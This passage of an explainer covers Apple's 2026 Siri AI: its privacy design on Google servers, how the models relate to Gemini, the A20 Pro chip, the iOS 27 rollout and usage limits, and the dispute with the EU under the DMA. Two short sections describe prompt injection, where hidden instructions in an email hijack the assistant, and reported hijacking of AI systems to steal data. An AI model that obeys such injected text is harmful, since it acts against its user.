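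Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, because an attacker could still deduce secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes (a side-channel attack), or somebody could tamper with a machine before it reaches the data center. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, Apple wants proof of the software from at least two independent vendors, so that compromising one vendor is not enough to fool the phone.

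The rest of the design limits how far an intruder could get. A separate process reads incoming network data, and the software that runs the model restarts often. The keys that decrypt requests are kept in their own virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer that has no contact with outside data.

Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, so people who tested Siri AI early may have used it with some protections missing. Apple also said it would publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers, and update its security guide later in the year. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, another executive at the June briefing, made the same point, according to *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI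 Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal.

### Does Siri AI run on Gemini?

Part of the confusion arises because Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of models and an assistant built on them (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Siri AI is not the Gemini assistant. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi said in June. He added that Apple used none of the models Google provides to its customers and none of the infrastructure Google uses to run them.

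Sources disagree about where Apple's models came from. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) says the new Siri "runs on a custom Gemini model", while MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says the cloud models are Apple's own and not Gemini models. Each account fits some of the five models better than others.

Subramanya said that the four models other than Cloud Pro were trained on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) interprets this refinement as distillation.

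In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model's responses to many prompts. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. Asked for the main ingredient of pie crust, a teacher might give flour a probability of 80 percent, butter 15 percent and gravel almost zero. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the single word "flour" because they also indicate that butter is a sensible answer and gravel is not.

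After training, the student model runs without the teacher. If Apple used distillation, Gemini influenced how AFM 3 Cloud answers, but no Gemini model runs when a user asks AFM 3 Cloud a question, and Google does not need to see the question. Distillation is the most natural reading of Subramanya's remark, though "outputs" could also mean something else, such as Gemini's grades for the answers of Apple's models.

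Cloud Pro may be much closer to Gemini. Subramanya said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Sullivan, citing a Bloomberg report of November 5, 2025, writes that Apple's largest model reportedly derives from a specialized version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would make it 60 times the size of Core Advanced. Willison also wrote that Apple was licensing a model derived from Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five models as distilled from Gemini, a stronger claim than Subramanya made.

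Apple officially says it built all five models "in collaboration with Google" and used "the technologies behind" Gemini, which could mean an adapted copy of Gemini or a new model based on similar methods. Federighi's denial does not rule out an adapted copy, because a version of Gemini made only for Apple would not be a model that Google provides to its other customers.

Four of Siri AI's models are Apple's, and Apple used Gemini's outputs to improve them. It is therefore wrong to say that Siri AI as a whole runs on Gemini. That description may be roughly right for requests that reach Cloud Pro, but Apple has not confirmed it or published what share of requests go there.

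Google also supplies the data centers for Cloud Pro. It probably supplied computing power for training too, since Apple says it trained the models on "cloud TPU accelerators", and TPUs are chips that Google designs.

The reported price is about $1 billion a year, four times the Siri settlement. This figure also comes from Bloomberg's November 2025 report, as cited by Sullivan. Apple and Google later announced a multi-year deal without disclosing the financial terms, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Bloomberg's report came out seven months before Apple unveiled Siri AI, so the final price could differ, and it's unclear whether the $1 billion includes the use of Google's data centers.

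### What the privacy guarantees don't cover

Apple's promise not to keep data applies to Private Cloud Compute, but a record of a request may still exist elsewhere. The Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple says the syncing is private, but somebody who picks up an unlocked phone may be able to read what its owner asked. Once Siri has added flour to a list in Stuff, Stuff's developer decides what happens to that information.

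Apple may also start collecting some requests from users who agree. In October, MacRumors found text in a test version of the Apple TV software for a setting "allowing Apple to collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri" to improve its models. Apple said in June that it did not train its models on user interactions. That could have been accurate if the setting is new and users have to turn it on, but the statement would then need an exception.

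Encryption also can't stop Siri from misusing information it is allowed to access. An email can contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user, an attack called prompt injection. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface" for prompt injection. Private Cloud Compute does not address this problem, because the server can run exactly the software Apple published and keep the request confidential while the model follows the attacker's instructions.

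Other criticisms are about how much outsiders can verify. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, welcomed Apple's openness but told Sullivan that consumers "often lack the expertise to inspect code". They have to rely on researchers and regulators. Sullivan argued in June that the security of the arrangement with Google rested largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to the same inspection as its own servers. Apple has essentially replied that it will, giving researchers the same depth of access. That is a good answer if Apple follows through, but users deciding today whether to tap "allow" on the Google Cloud pop-up have to judge whether it has.

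Apple (2026) published an outside audit by Ernst & Young of its controls over the system that sets up PCC servers. The audit is of limited help because it covers May 2025 through April 2026, ending more than a month before Apple announced the move into Google's data centers.

Some businesses must also be able to show where their data goes. A developer asked on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, how anyone could verify where a given request had been processed, and whether companies in regulated industries could keep their requests within a particular region. Apple's guarantees cover what software a server runs and what it does with the data, but a hospital or a bank may also need to know which country the server is in.

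## What does the A20 Pro chip add?

The A20 Pro speeds up the AI models that run on the phone, but Siri AI does not require it. According to a footnote in Apple's press release for the Pro phones, the assistant needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence and is set to a supported language. The iPhone 15 Pro, released three years earlier, qualifies.

Apple put the A20 Pro in both iPhone 18 Pro models and the Duo. It matters most for requests that stay on the phone, and for steps that always happen there, such as turning speech into text and searching the user's messages. When Siri sends a request to a server, the server's chips do most of the computing, so a faster phone shortens the wait less.

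### What changed from the A19 Pro

An iPhone chip contains several kinds of processor. The CPU runs most ordinary software. The GPU draws graphics by doing many similar calculations at once, which also makes it good at AI. The Neural Engine does only the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Apple also builds Neural Accelerators, small units that do the same arithmetic, into the cores of the CPU and GPU.

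The table compares the A20 Pro with the A19 Pro in last year's iPhone 17 Pro. The figures come from Apple's press release and *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications*, and from TidBITS's *iPhone 18 Pro Gets A20 Pro and Variable Aperture Camera*.

| Part | A19 Pro | A20 Pro | Apple's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 3-nanometer | 2-nanometer | No separate figure |
| CPU | 6 cores | 6 cores (2 "super", 4 efficiency), now with Neural Accelerators | Up to 20 percent faster |
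| GPU | 6 cores | 7 cores | Up to 40 percent faster |
| Neural Engine | 16 cores | 32 cores, in two groups of 16 | Double the AI processing power |
| Memory bandwidth | Not published | Not published | 50 percent more |
| Position of memory | On top of the processor | Beside the processor | Up to 40 percent better sustained performance, together with new cooling |

"2-nanometer" names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer describes the size of any particular part. The A20 Pro is the first smartphone processor that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has made with this process, which fits more transistors into a smaller area (Triggs, 2026, *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*). Smaller transistors also generally use less energy per calculation. Apple seems to have used some of the extra room for the seventh GPU core and the 16 additional Neural Engine cores.

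TechSpot reported that all six CPU cores have Neural Accelerators, so the Neural Engine and GPU no longer have to do all the AI work. The accelerators are probably most useful for short jobs, where sending data to another processor would take longer than doing the calculation on the CPU.

Apple's claim of double the AI processing power matches the doubling of Neural Engine cores, so it seems to describe maximum capacity. Apple's press release has footnotes explaining how it tested battery life and charging, but none explaining this figure. A real task will run twice as fast only if it runs entirely on the Neural Engine and is never delayed waiting for data.

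### Why a language model needs memory bandwidth

A language model first processes its prompt. For Siri, the prompt includes the user's words and whatever the phone has added, such as an email or the actions that apps offer. The model splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Because it has the whole prompt from the start, it can apply each of its weights (the parameters it learned in training) to many tokens in parallel. The arithmetic therefore takes longer than fetching the weights from memory.

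Apple found the same pattern when it tested language models on MacBook Pros with M4 and M5 chips. Computing speed limited how soon a model produced its first token. The tests used prompts of 4,096 tokens and measured the wait for the first token separately from how fast the model generated the next 128.

When the model writes the answer, however, each token depends on the one before, so it has to produce them one at a time and read its weights from memory again for each. Each pass requires little arithmetic, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

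The phone can't avoid this by keeping the weights on the processor, because the chip's caches, its small stores of fast memory, can't hold them. In an analysis of leaked chip images, Notebookcheck reported that the A20 Pro's fastest CPU cores share a 16-megabyte cache. Apple's smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, would take up about 750 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling on writing speed:

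maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Apple says bandwidth rose by 50 percent but does not give the bandwidth itself. Before the launch, iClarified (2026) relayed a leak that the A20 Pro exchanges 96 bits with memory at a time, up from 64 for the A19 Pro. That is exactly 50 percent more, and Apple calls the connection the widest in any iPhone, according to MacTech (2026). An earlier leak had pointed to a newer type of memory, LPDDR6, but faster memory on a wider connection should have raised bandwidth by more than 50 percent. The official figure therefore fits the same memory type as before, LPDDR5X, at the same speed.

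Suppose this memory sends 9.6 billion bits per second along each line, a typical speed for fast LPDDR5X. The A19 Pro's 64 lines would then carry 76.8 gigabytes per second, and the A20 Pro's 96 lines would carry 115.2. Dividing by 0.75 gigabytes of weights gives a ceiling of about 102 tokens per second on the older chip and 154 on the newer one. Both figures are illustrative, but the ceiling rises by half for any memory speed and model size, as long as both are the same on the two phones.

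We can estimate the wait for the first token by assuming that a model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads. AFM 3 Core would then need about 9 trillion calculations to read a 1,500-token prompt, roughly a long email plus instructions. We also assume that the older Neural Engine does 10 trillion useful calculations per second and the newer one does 20 trillion. Apple has not published either rate.

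| Illustrative request | A19 Pro | A20 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 1,500-token prompt | 0.90 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Write a 50-token reply | 0.49 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| **Total, short reply** | **1.39 seconds** | **0.78 seconds** |
| Write a 300-token reply | 2.93 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| **Total, long reply** | **3.83 seconds** | **2.40 seconds** |

The faster Neural Engine saves almost three times as much time as the extra bandwidth on the short reply, but about half as much on the long one. Many Siri requests resemble the short case, because the model reads a lot (a message, a screen, a list of possible actions) and writes only a brief answer or an instruction to an app. Drafting an email is more like the long case.

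Real phones will be slower than this because the model also has to read its stored data on the conversation so far, and other software uses the same memory. If Apple runs a model on the GPU instead of the Neural Engine, doubling the Neural Engine would not shorten the wait.

Users who read an answer as it appears may not notice a higher writing speed, because most adults read about four words per second and even the older chip's theoretical maximum is many times that. The difference should be easier to notice when Siri has to finish writing before the result is useful, for example when it fills in the details of an action in an app.

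Apple could instead use the extra bandwidth to run a bigger model. By the same calculation, the A20 Pro could run a model with 4.5 billion parameters as quickly as the A19 Pro runs one with 3 billion.

The speed of the larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is harder to estimate. With 1 billion to 4 billion parameters active at a time and the same compression, its maximum on the A20 Pro would be between 115 and 461 tokens per second. But the model's speed also depends on flash storage, which faster working memory does not speed up.

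### Moving the memory to release heat

Heavy work heats a phone's chip, and the phone slows the chip down to prevent overheating. *Sustained performance* is the chip's speed after several minutes of heavy work.

In earlier iPhones, Apple stacked the memory directly on top of the processor. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) explains that this kept delays between the two short, but it also concentrated heat in one place. The memory also sat between the processor and any cooling hardware above it.

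Apple put the two side by side in the A20 Pro, borrowing from the design of its Mac chips. The processor can now touch the phone's vapor chamber directly. A vapor chamber is a flat, sealed metal container with a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates over the hot chip, spreads as vapor, condenses on cooler parts of the metal and flows back. The iPhone 18 Pro's chamber uses deionized water and has three times the surface area of last year's, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's Redesigned Vapor Chamber Triples Cooling Surface Area* (2026).

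Apple says the new packaging and cooling improve sustained performance by up to 40 percent over the iPhone 17 Pro. According to MacTech, Apple also claims twice the sustained performance of the iPhone 16 Pro.

Cooling probably matters less to Siri than to games or long video recordings, because a request that takes a second or two ends before the chip heats up much. It should help more with AI work that lasts minutes, such as analyzing a large photo library, or with a Siri request made when the phone is already hot.

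### Do independent tests support Apple's claims?

After the keynote, Notebookcheck advised readers to wait for independent data because all the figures came from Apple. The first results appeared within a day on Geekbench, a widely used speed test whose users upload their scores.

The CPU scores were slightly better than Apple had promised. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026) put the gain over the iPhone 17 Pro at 21 to 23 percent on tasks that use one core and 27 to 28 percent on tasks that use several. MacRumors called the results unconfirmed because the phones had not yet reached customers.

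Notebookcheck reported a graphics result that almost exactly matched Apple's claim. An A20 Pro scored 64,069, 40 percent more than the 45,683 scored by an A19 Pro in an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Notebookcheck also compared the CPU with Xiaomi's Xring O3, a ten-core chip in a large tablet. The A20 Pro was about 28 percent faster with one core, but the Xiaomi chip was roughly 14 percent faster with all cores. This does not contradict Apple's claim to have the fastest CPU in a smartphone, because the Xiaomi device was a tablet.

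Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max benchmarks*, published the day before the phones went on sale, called the two models the fastest phones the site had ever tested. Its lab tests covered CPU, graphics, AI and sustained performance. Qureshi (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro Obliterates Samsung’s Galaxy S26 Ultra in Benchmarks*, took the results to mean that Apple's lead over the best Android phones had grown. Triggs was more cautious about how long that lead would last, since Qualcomm and MediaTek both had new chips due before the end of the year.

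Teardowns support Apple's description of the cooling. *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye* (Chamberlain, 2026) reports that the repair company iFixit found a "much larger cooling system" when it opened the phones. TechSpot's *iPhone 18 Pro teardown highlights mechanical camera aperture* (2026) describes the processor and memory as side by side, with the processor attached to the vapor chamber. A teardown cannot show how much faster the phone runs when hot, and TechSpot repeats Apple's figure of 40 percent for that improvement.

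*Test Apple iPhone 18 Pro*, Herbrich's full review in Notebookcheck's German edition on October 14, gives the most critical assessment. Herbrich gave the phone 90 percent and praised its enormous performance, but concluded that the new cooling is less efficient than last year's and that Apple has run into physical limits by putting so much power into a compact phone.

This finding counts against Apple's account of the cooling, but both could be partly right. In an invented example, the older phone slows from a speed of 100 to 70 as it heats up, and the newer one slows from 140 to 84. The newer phone loses 40 percent of its speed and the older one only 30 percent, but the newer one is still 20 percent faster when both are hot. The better performer can therefore depend on whether a test measures the share of speed kept or the final speed. Apple's "up to" also allows for smaller gains in many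 tasks. Herbrich tested the smaller Pro, and the Pro Max has a bigger body to spread the heat.

The Geekbench CPU and graphics scores are little help in judging the two changes that matter most for running a language model, the doubled Neural Engine and the extra bandwidth. A better test would run the same model on an iPhone 17 Pro and an iPhone 18 Pro and time the first token separately from the rest, as Apple did with its Macs. That test would not measure Siri's total response time, because Siri also has to search the phone's index and wait for apps and sometimes a server.

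### Siri AI on older chips

Some Siri AI features depend on the iPhone's chip, but the cutoff Apple set in June was the A19 Pro, one generation before the A20 Pro. Last year's phones with the A19 Pro can already run AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has better voices and dictation, so their owners don't need a new phone to get it.

Some AI-related features are limited to the new phones for other reasons. Apple Reference Image, for example, needs the iPhone 18 Pro's new camera sensor, and it isn't part of Siri AI.

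The chip's remaining advantage is speed. The TidBITS reviewer tested the iOS 27 beta on a year-old iPhone 17, which has the standard A19 chip. The reviewer didn't call the phone slow but often felt it could be quicker, especially when using Siri AI and Apple's other AI features. That is one person's impression of unfinished software, and some of the delay may have come from Apple's servers, which a new phone would not fix. The reviewer still planned to buy an iPhone 18 Pro, partly for its performance and partly because Apple had not released a standard iPhone 18.

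The A20 Pro may become more important as Apple's models grow. Herbrich expects its performance to be enough for future AI applications for years, and Apple has already reserved one on-device model for newer phones and could do so again. That is a reason to expect the phone to age well, but it doesn't give buyers an extra feature now. Chamberlain advised owners of recent iPhones to skip the upgrade, mainly because most people would barely notice the improvement in the photos. For someone who needs a phone and mostly wants Siri AI, the iPhone 17 is still $300 less than the cheapest phone with an A20 Pro, even after a $100 price increase to $899.

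## When did iOS 27 arrive, and who could use Siri AI?

Apple released iOS 27 on Monday, September 14, 2026, as a free update for the iPhone 11 and later models. To use Siri AI at launch, people needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, had to set it to English and had to be at least 13. Apple did not offer the assistant on iPhones in the EU or anywhere in China. Apple has since added five languages, and it will start selling higher daily limits for Siri AI with iOS 27.3, which should arrive in mid-December.

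### From the first beta to the public release

| Date (2026) | Version | What it meant for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 | First developer beta | Developers could ask to try it |
| July | First public beta | The public could test it |
| September 14 | iOS 27 | General release, as a beta in English |
| October 26 | iOS 27.2 | Five more languages, and a memory of past conversations |
| November 16 | Second beta of iOS 27.3 | Daily limits, with higher ones for some subscribers |
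| December 7 | Release candidate of iOS 27.3 | Near-final version, with more actions in Apple's apps |

Apple included Siri AI in the first developer betas for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, and in a later one for the Apple Watch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). After installing the beta, developers also had to join a waiting list in the Siri settings to use the assistant, according to the small technology site Gotechtor.

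The public beta of iOS 27 was out by July 15, when Smith (2026) described it for Engadget in *iOS 27 preview*. Apple announced the final release date at its September 9 event and met it. The conditions for the general release that Apple published on the day of the event did not include a waiting list.

### Which devices qualify

Siri AI needs a phone that can run Apple Intelligence, and many phones that can install iOS 27 cannot.

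| iPhone models | iOS 27 | Apple Intelligence and Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 through iPhone 14 generations | Yes | No |
| iPhone 15 and 15 Plus | Yes | No |
| iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max | Yes | Yes |
| All iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 models, and iPhone Air | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 18 Pro Max and Duo | Yes | Yes |

Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says that three and a half generations of iPhone can use Siri AI. The half is the 2023 generation, in which only the Pro models qualify, probably because the iPhone 15 Pro has 8 gigabytes of memory and the iPhone 15 has 6.

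An iPhone 14 owner in Texas, for example, could install iOS 27 on September 14 and get the refined design, the new parental controls and, if Apple is right, a more responsive phone. But she would still have the older Siri. No update is likely to change that, so she would need a different phone to use Siri AI.

Engadget also wrote that the larger on-device model runs on the "iPhone 17, 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air". It probably meant the 17 Pro, because neither Apple's June list nor Gotechtor's includes the standard iPhone 17.

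Siri AI runs on the latest iPad mini, iPad Air and Pro models with an M1 chip or newer, and all MacBooks with M-series chips. The Apple Watch cutoff is stricter, and Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* noted that even the first Apple Watch Ultra, from 2022, is too old.

TidBITS's estimate for the class action over the delayed Siri includes roughly 37 million iPhones in the United States, all of which can run Siri AI. The total number of capable phones is probably higher now, because Apple has sold newer models since. Some owners may never have installed iOS 27 or tried the assistant.

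### Languages and iOS 27.2

At launch, Apple Intelligence worked in 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, but Siri AI worked only in English. Apple Intelligence depends on the language settings of both the phone and Siri, not on where the owner lives. Someone who reads English well could therefore get Siri AI early by switching both Siri and the whole phone to English.

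Apple began testing Siri AI in more languages with the first beta of iOS 27.2 on September 16, two days after iOS 27's public release, according to Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (2026). Apple released the finished update on October 26, adding French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, as it had promised in September. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that speakers of these languages could now use the assistant to find personal information and carry out tasks with several steps.

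On September 14, a French speaker in Montreal with an iPhone 16 could use Apple Intelligence in French, but she had to switch her phone to English to use Siri AI. She could switch back on October 26 if the new French support covers Canadian French, which is unclear because Apple wrote only "French" in its September announcement.

Siri AI, the main feature of Apple Intelligence, is not yet available in German, as Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri AI* on the German site ifun. It is also unavailable in Italian, Dutch, Chinese and some other languages that Apple Intelligence supports. Adding these languages would not be enough to give many of their speakers access, because they live in the EU or China.

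iOS 27.2 also changed what Siri AI can do. It can now recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask about a restaurant that Siri recommended last week. Pandey (2026), in *Everything new in iOS 27.2*, lists Suggested Actions in Messages among the other additions.

The iPhone Duo, which Apple had scheduled for release on October 23, apparently came with its own version of the software, iOS 27.1. According to MacRumors, iOS 27.2 put all the models on the same version, so Duo buyers used separate software for only a few days. On November 9, Apple released iOS 27.2.1, which fixed security flaws, including one that could let an attacker join an iMessage group chat.

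### Daily limits and what it costs to raise them

Siri AI is free, but Apple pays for the servers that handle its harder requests. In June Apple announced daily limits for some Apple Intelligence features and said that subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage service, would get higher limits. When asked about this on the July earnings call, Cook mentioned "some kind of upgrade possibilities" but gave no details, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026).

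The September terms were not much clearer. Apple promised expanded access "for a fee in the future", but MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) noted that the company had not said how much it would charge or how. Apple was also inconsistent about whether usage limits already existed. It wrote in the press release for the Pro phones that Siri AI and other server features "are subject to daily usage limits", but wrote on its support page that it would introduce limits "in the future".

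On November 16, with the second beta of iOS 27.3, Apple explained how people would pay but not how much usage they would get. The first three columns below come from Apple's updated support page, as quoted in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026). The last column applies Apple's multipliers to a leaked figure for the free limit.

| Plan | Daily limit for Siri AI and other server features | Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts | Siri AI requests per day, if the leak is right |
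|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard | No | 20 |
| iCloud+ 50 GB | Standard | No | 20 |
| iCloud+ 200 GB | Up to 2 times standard | Yes | Up to 40 |
| iCloud+ 2 TB | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access | Up to 100 |
| iCloud+ 6 TB | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 200 |
| iCloud+ 12 TB | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times | Up to 400 |

The cheapest way to raise the limit is the 200 GB plan, which costs $2.99 a month in the United States. Apple is not raising the price of its plans, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026), so people who already pay for 200 GB or more will get the higher limit at no extra cost. Apple has not announced a plan for Siri AI alone, so anyone who wants more requests must also buy the storage.

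Apple calls the standard limit "generous" but has not published it. Chawake (2026) reported on December 2, in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, that the free allowance would fall from 320 requests per device to 20.

If both numbers are right, a free user would need 16 times the new allowance to get the old one back, and only the 12 TB plan offers that much. But this is one leak about unfinished software, and Apple says that limits vary with the complexity of the request and the demand on its servers, so there may be no fixed number. However, van Genabith (2026) wrote in *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate* that some testers had used up their day's allowance after a few fairly simple requests, which is some support for a low limit.

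*Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) explains that users who reach the limit can still ask Siri to set a timer or text a contact, but advanced requests pause until the next day or until the user upgrades. Asking Siri to text somebody an address and say when to leave home is an advanced request. Users may not always know beforehand which requests count, because the phone's software decides what to send to a server.

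Each device has a separate allowance for each category of feature, so making pictures in Image Playground should not use up Siri requests, and a person with an iPhone and a Mac should have two free allowances. A device uses its own allowance first, then the subscriber's iCloud+ allowance, which families share.

Unused requests don't carry over. The allowance resets around midnight in the time zone of the user's Apple account region, even when the user is traveling, so someone with a UK account visiting Tokyo in December would get new requests around 9 a.m. local time.

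Paying for iCloud+ will not raise the Siri AI limit everywhere. The UK is one exception, and AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) found that Apple had not given a reason for such exceptions. A mother in London with an iPhone 15 Pro and a 2 TB plan has been able to use Siri AI since September 14, but she will have the same daily limit as somebody who pays nothing. Her 12-year-old son, who has a newer iPhone 17, can't use Siri AI until he turns 13.

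It is less clear which plans raise the limit in Canada. Gizchina wrote that the cheapest paid plan there gives no extra access, but that plan, with 50 GB, gives none in any country. If Gizchina meant the cheapest plan that raises the limit elsewhere, the iPhone owner in Montreal would need at least the 2 TB plan.

Apple seems to be putting a paywall on the use of its largest model, Cloud Pro, in Shortcuts (an app for automating tasks). In September, Apple listed this among the features with limits, but in the November table it requires at least the 200 GB plan.

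### What else is in iOS 27.3

Apple still had not delivered everything it had announced for iOS 27 when it released the first beta of iOS 27.3 on November 3. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) listed a redesigned Health app, with guidance from Apple Intelligence, among the missing features.

*What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the second beta of iOS 27.3 gave Siri access to Health app data and the full text of a web page open in Safari. Until then, Siri may have been able to use only the part of a page visible on the screen. A user could now presumably ask about the last paragraph of a long article without scrolling to it.

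The third beta of iOS 27.3, which reached developers on November 30 and public testers a day later, fixed a privacy bug in Siri AI, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026). MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported that Siri AI could do more in and across Apple's apps and that developers could now create actions for it. Developers could already define actions through app intents, so this probably means new kinds of action.

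On December 7, Apple gave developers the release candidate, which becomes the public version if nobody finds more bugs. Outside the EU, it adds Siri AI tasks in Mail, Calendar, Contacts and other apps. Van Genabith expected Apple to release the update to everyone the following week, along with the daily limits.

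## Why were the EU and China left out?

Apple left out the EU and China for different reasons. In the EU, a competition law requires Apple to offer rival assistants the same access to the iPhone that Siri AI has, and Apple could not agree with the European Commission, which enforces the law, on how and when to do so. In China, companies need official approval to offer generative AI to the public. Apple recently got approval for some AI features that rely on a Chinese partner, but its first release there will not include Siri AI.

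The footnote in Apple's press release, unlike the keynote slide, named only the EU. Siri AI is nevertheless unavailable on every device in China, while people in the EU can use it on some devices.

### Which devices the EU exclusion covers

On June 8, the day it unveiled Siri AI, Apple announced the EU exclusion in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). The exclusion applies to the 27 member states, so the UK is unaffected. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places competition duties on the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers, but only for the services that the European Commission has designated. Apple's designated services are the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

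| Operating system | Device | Designated under the DMA? | Siri AI in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | iPhone | Yes | No |
| iPadOS | iPad | Yes | No |
| watchOS | Apple Watch | No | No |
| macOS | Mac | No | Yes |
| visionOS | Vision Pro | No | Yes |

The Apple Watch is the only device that doesn't fit the pattern. Siri AI works on the watch only if the paired iPhone also has it, and EU users don't have Siri AI on their iPhones. They should therefore also miss Live Rewind and Siri Recap, the listening features from the keynote.

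Siri is not on the Commission's list of designated services either. But the Commission applies the DMA to any AI embedded in a designated service, so Apple's duty comes from its designated operating systems.

The Mac exception is good evidence that the DMA is the obstacle. If the obstacle were European privacy law, for example, Apple would face it on the Mac too, where Siri AI can search the same person's email.

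In Munich, someone with a MacBook can ask Siri AI to find a hotel confirmation, though not yet in German. Their iPhone 18 Pro still has the older Siri. It also lacks the Siri app, the new writing tools, the camera's Siri mode and the expanded version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera is pointed at. Developers in the EU can't test Siri AI features for their iPhone apps, even if most of their customers are American.

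The exclusion may also have kept one new device out of the EU. On October 13, Apple announced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, and said in the small print that the device would not be sold in the EU. MobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) attributes this to the lack of Siri AI there.

### What Article 6(7) requires

The dispute is about Article 6(7) of the DMA, which covers interoperability. A company that controls a designated operating system must give other companies' products free access to the same hardware and software features that its own products use. Siri AI can search the user's messages, email and photos, read the screen and run actions in other apps, so Apple would have to open those abilities to its competitors.

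If Apple launched Siri AI on iPhones in France, a user there who preferred ChatGPT should be able to let it find her mom's pie recipe and add the ingredients to a shopping list, as Siri did in the keynote. The Commission says this access is "subject to user consent", so installing ChatGPT would not by itself allow it to read her mail.

Article 6(7) requires equal treatment but does not require Apple to offer any particular feature. As long as Siri does not have these abilities on European iPhones, Apple does not have to give them to anyone else. The Commission agrees that Apple alone decides whether to launch. For now, European iPhone owners have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same access.

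Launching without equal access would be risky for Apple. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations. Apple's annual sales are roughly $400 billion, so a 10 percent fine would be about $40 billion. As a last resort, the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business.

### Apple's security case

In its June statement, Apple said regulators had an "extreme interpretation" of the law. It said that as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU, it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. Such an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and take actions without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple added that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

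These dangers are real. An assistant reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. A dishonest company could also copy a user's mailbox to its own servers without hijacking anything, once she tapped "allow". Apple built Private Cloud Compute to prevent similar misuse of Siri requests, but a rival's servers may have no comparable protection.

However, an attacker could also try to hijack Siri AI, which would have the same access. Apple therefore has to show that rival assistants would be more dangerous than Siri AI, for example because they would lack its safeguards.

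Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple did not explain in the statement how the agent would work, but it would presumably control assistants' access to the user's data. For example, a rival assistant looking for a flight number might have to ask the agent for it instead of reading the whole mailbox itself. The phone would then do the search and share only the relevant email. The agent could also ask the user to confirm before an assistant sent a message or bought something.

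This would be a sensible way to limit the damage from a bad assistant. But Apple would presumably run the intermediary and decide what rivals could ask for, so they would depend on Apple. If Siri could search the mailbox directly while ChatGPT had to go through a slower or more restrictive agent, Apple would still have an advantage. Regulators would need to test whether both assistants could do the same tasks equally well.

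### Did Apple ask for a phase-in or an exemption?

Apple says it proposed launching Siri AI in the EU and phasing in the Trusted System Agent over 18 months. The Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that complied with the law "beyond asking for an exemption from the law of 18+ months".

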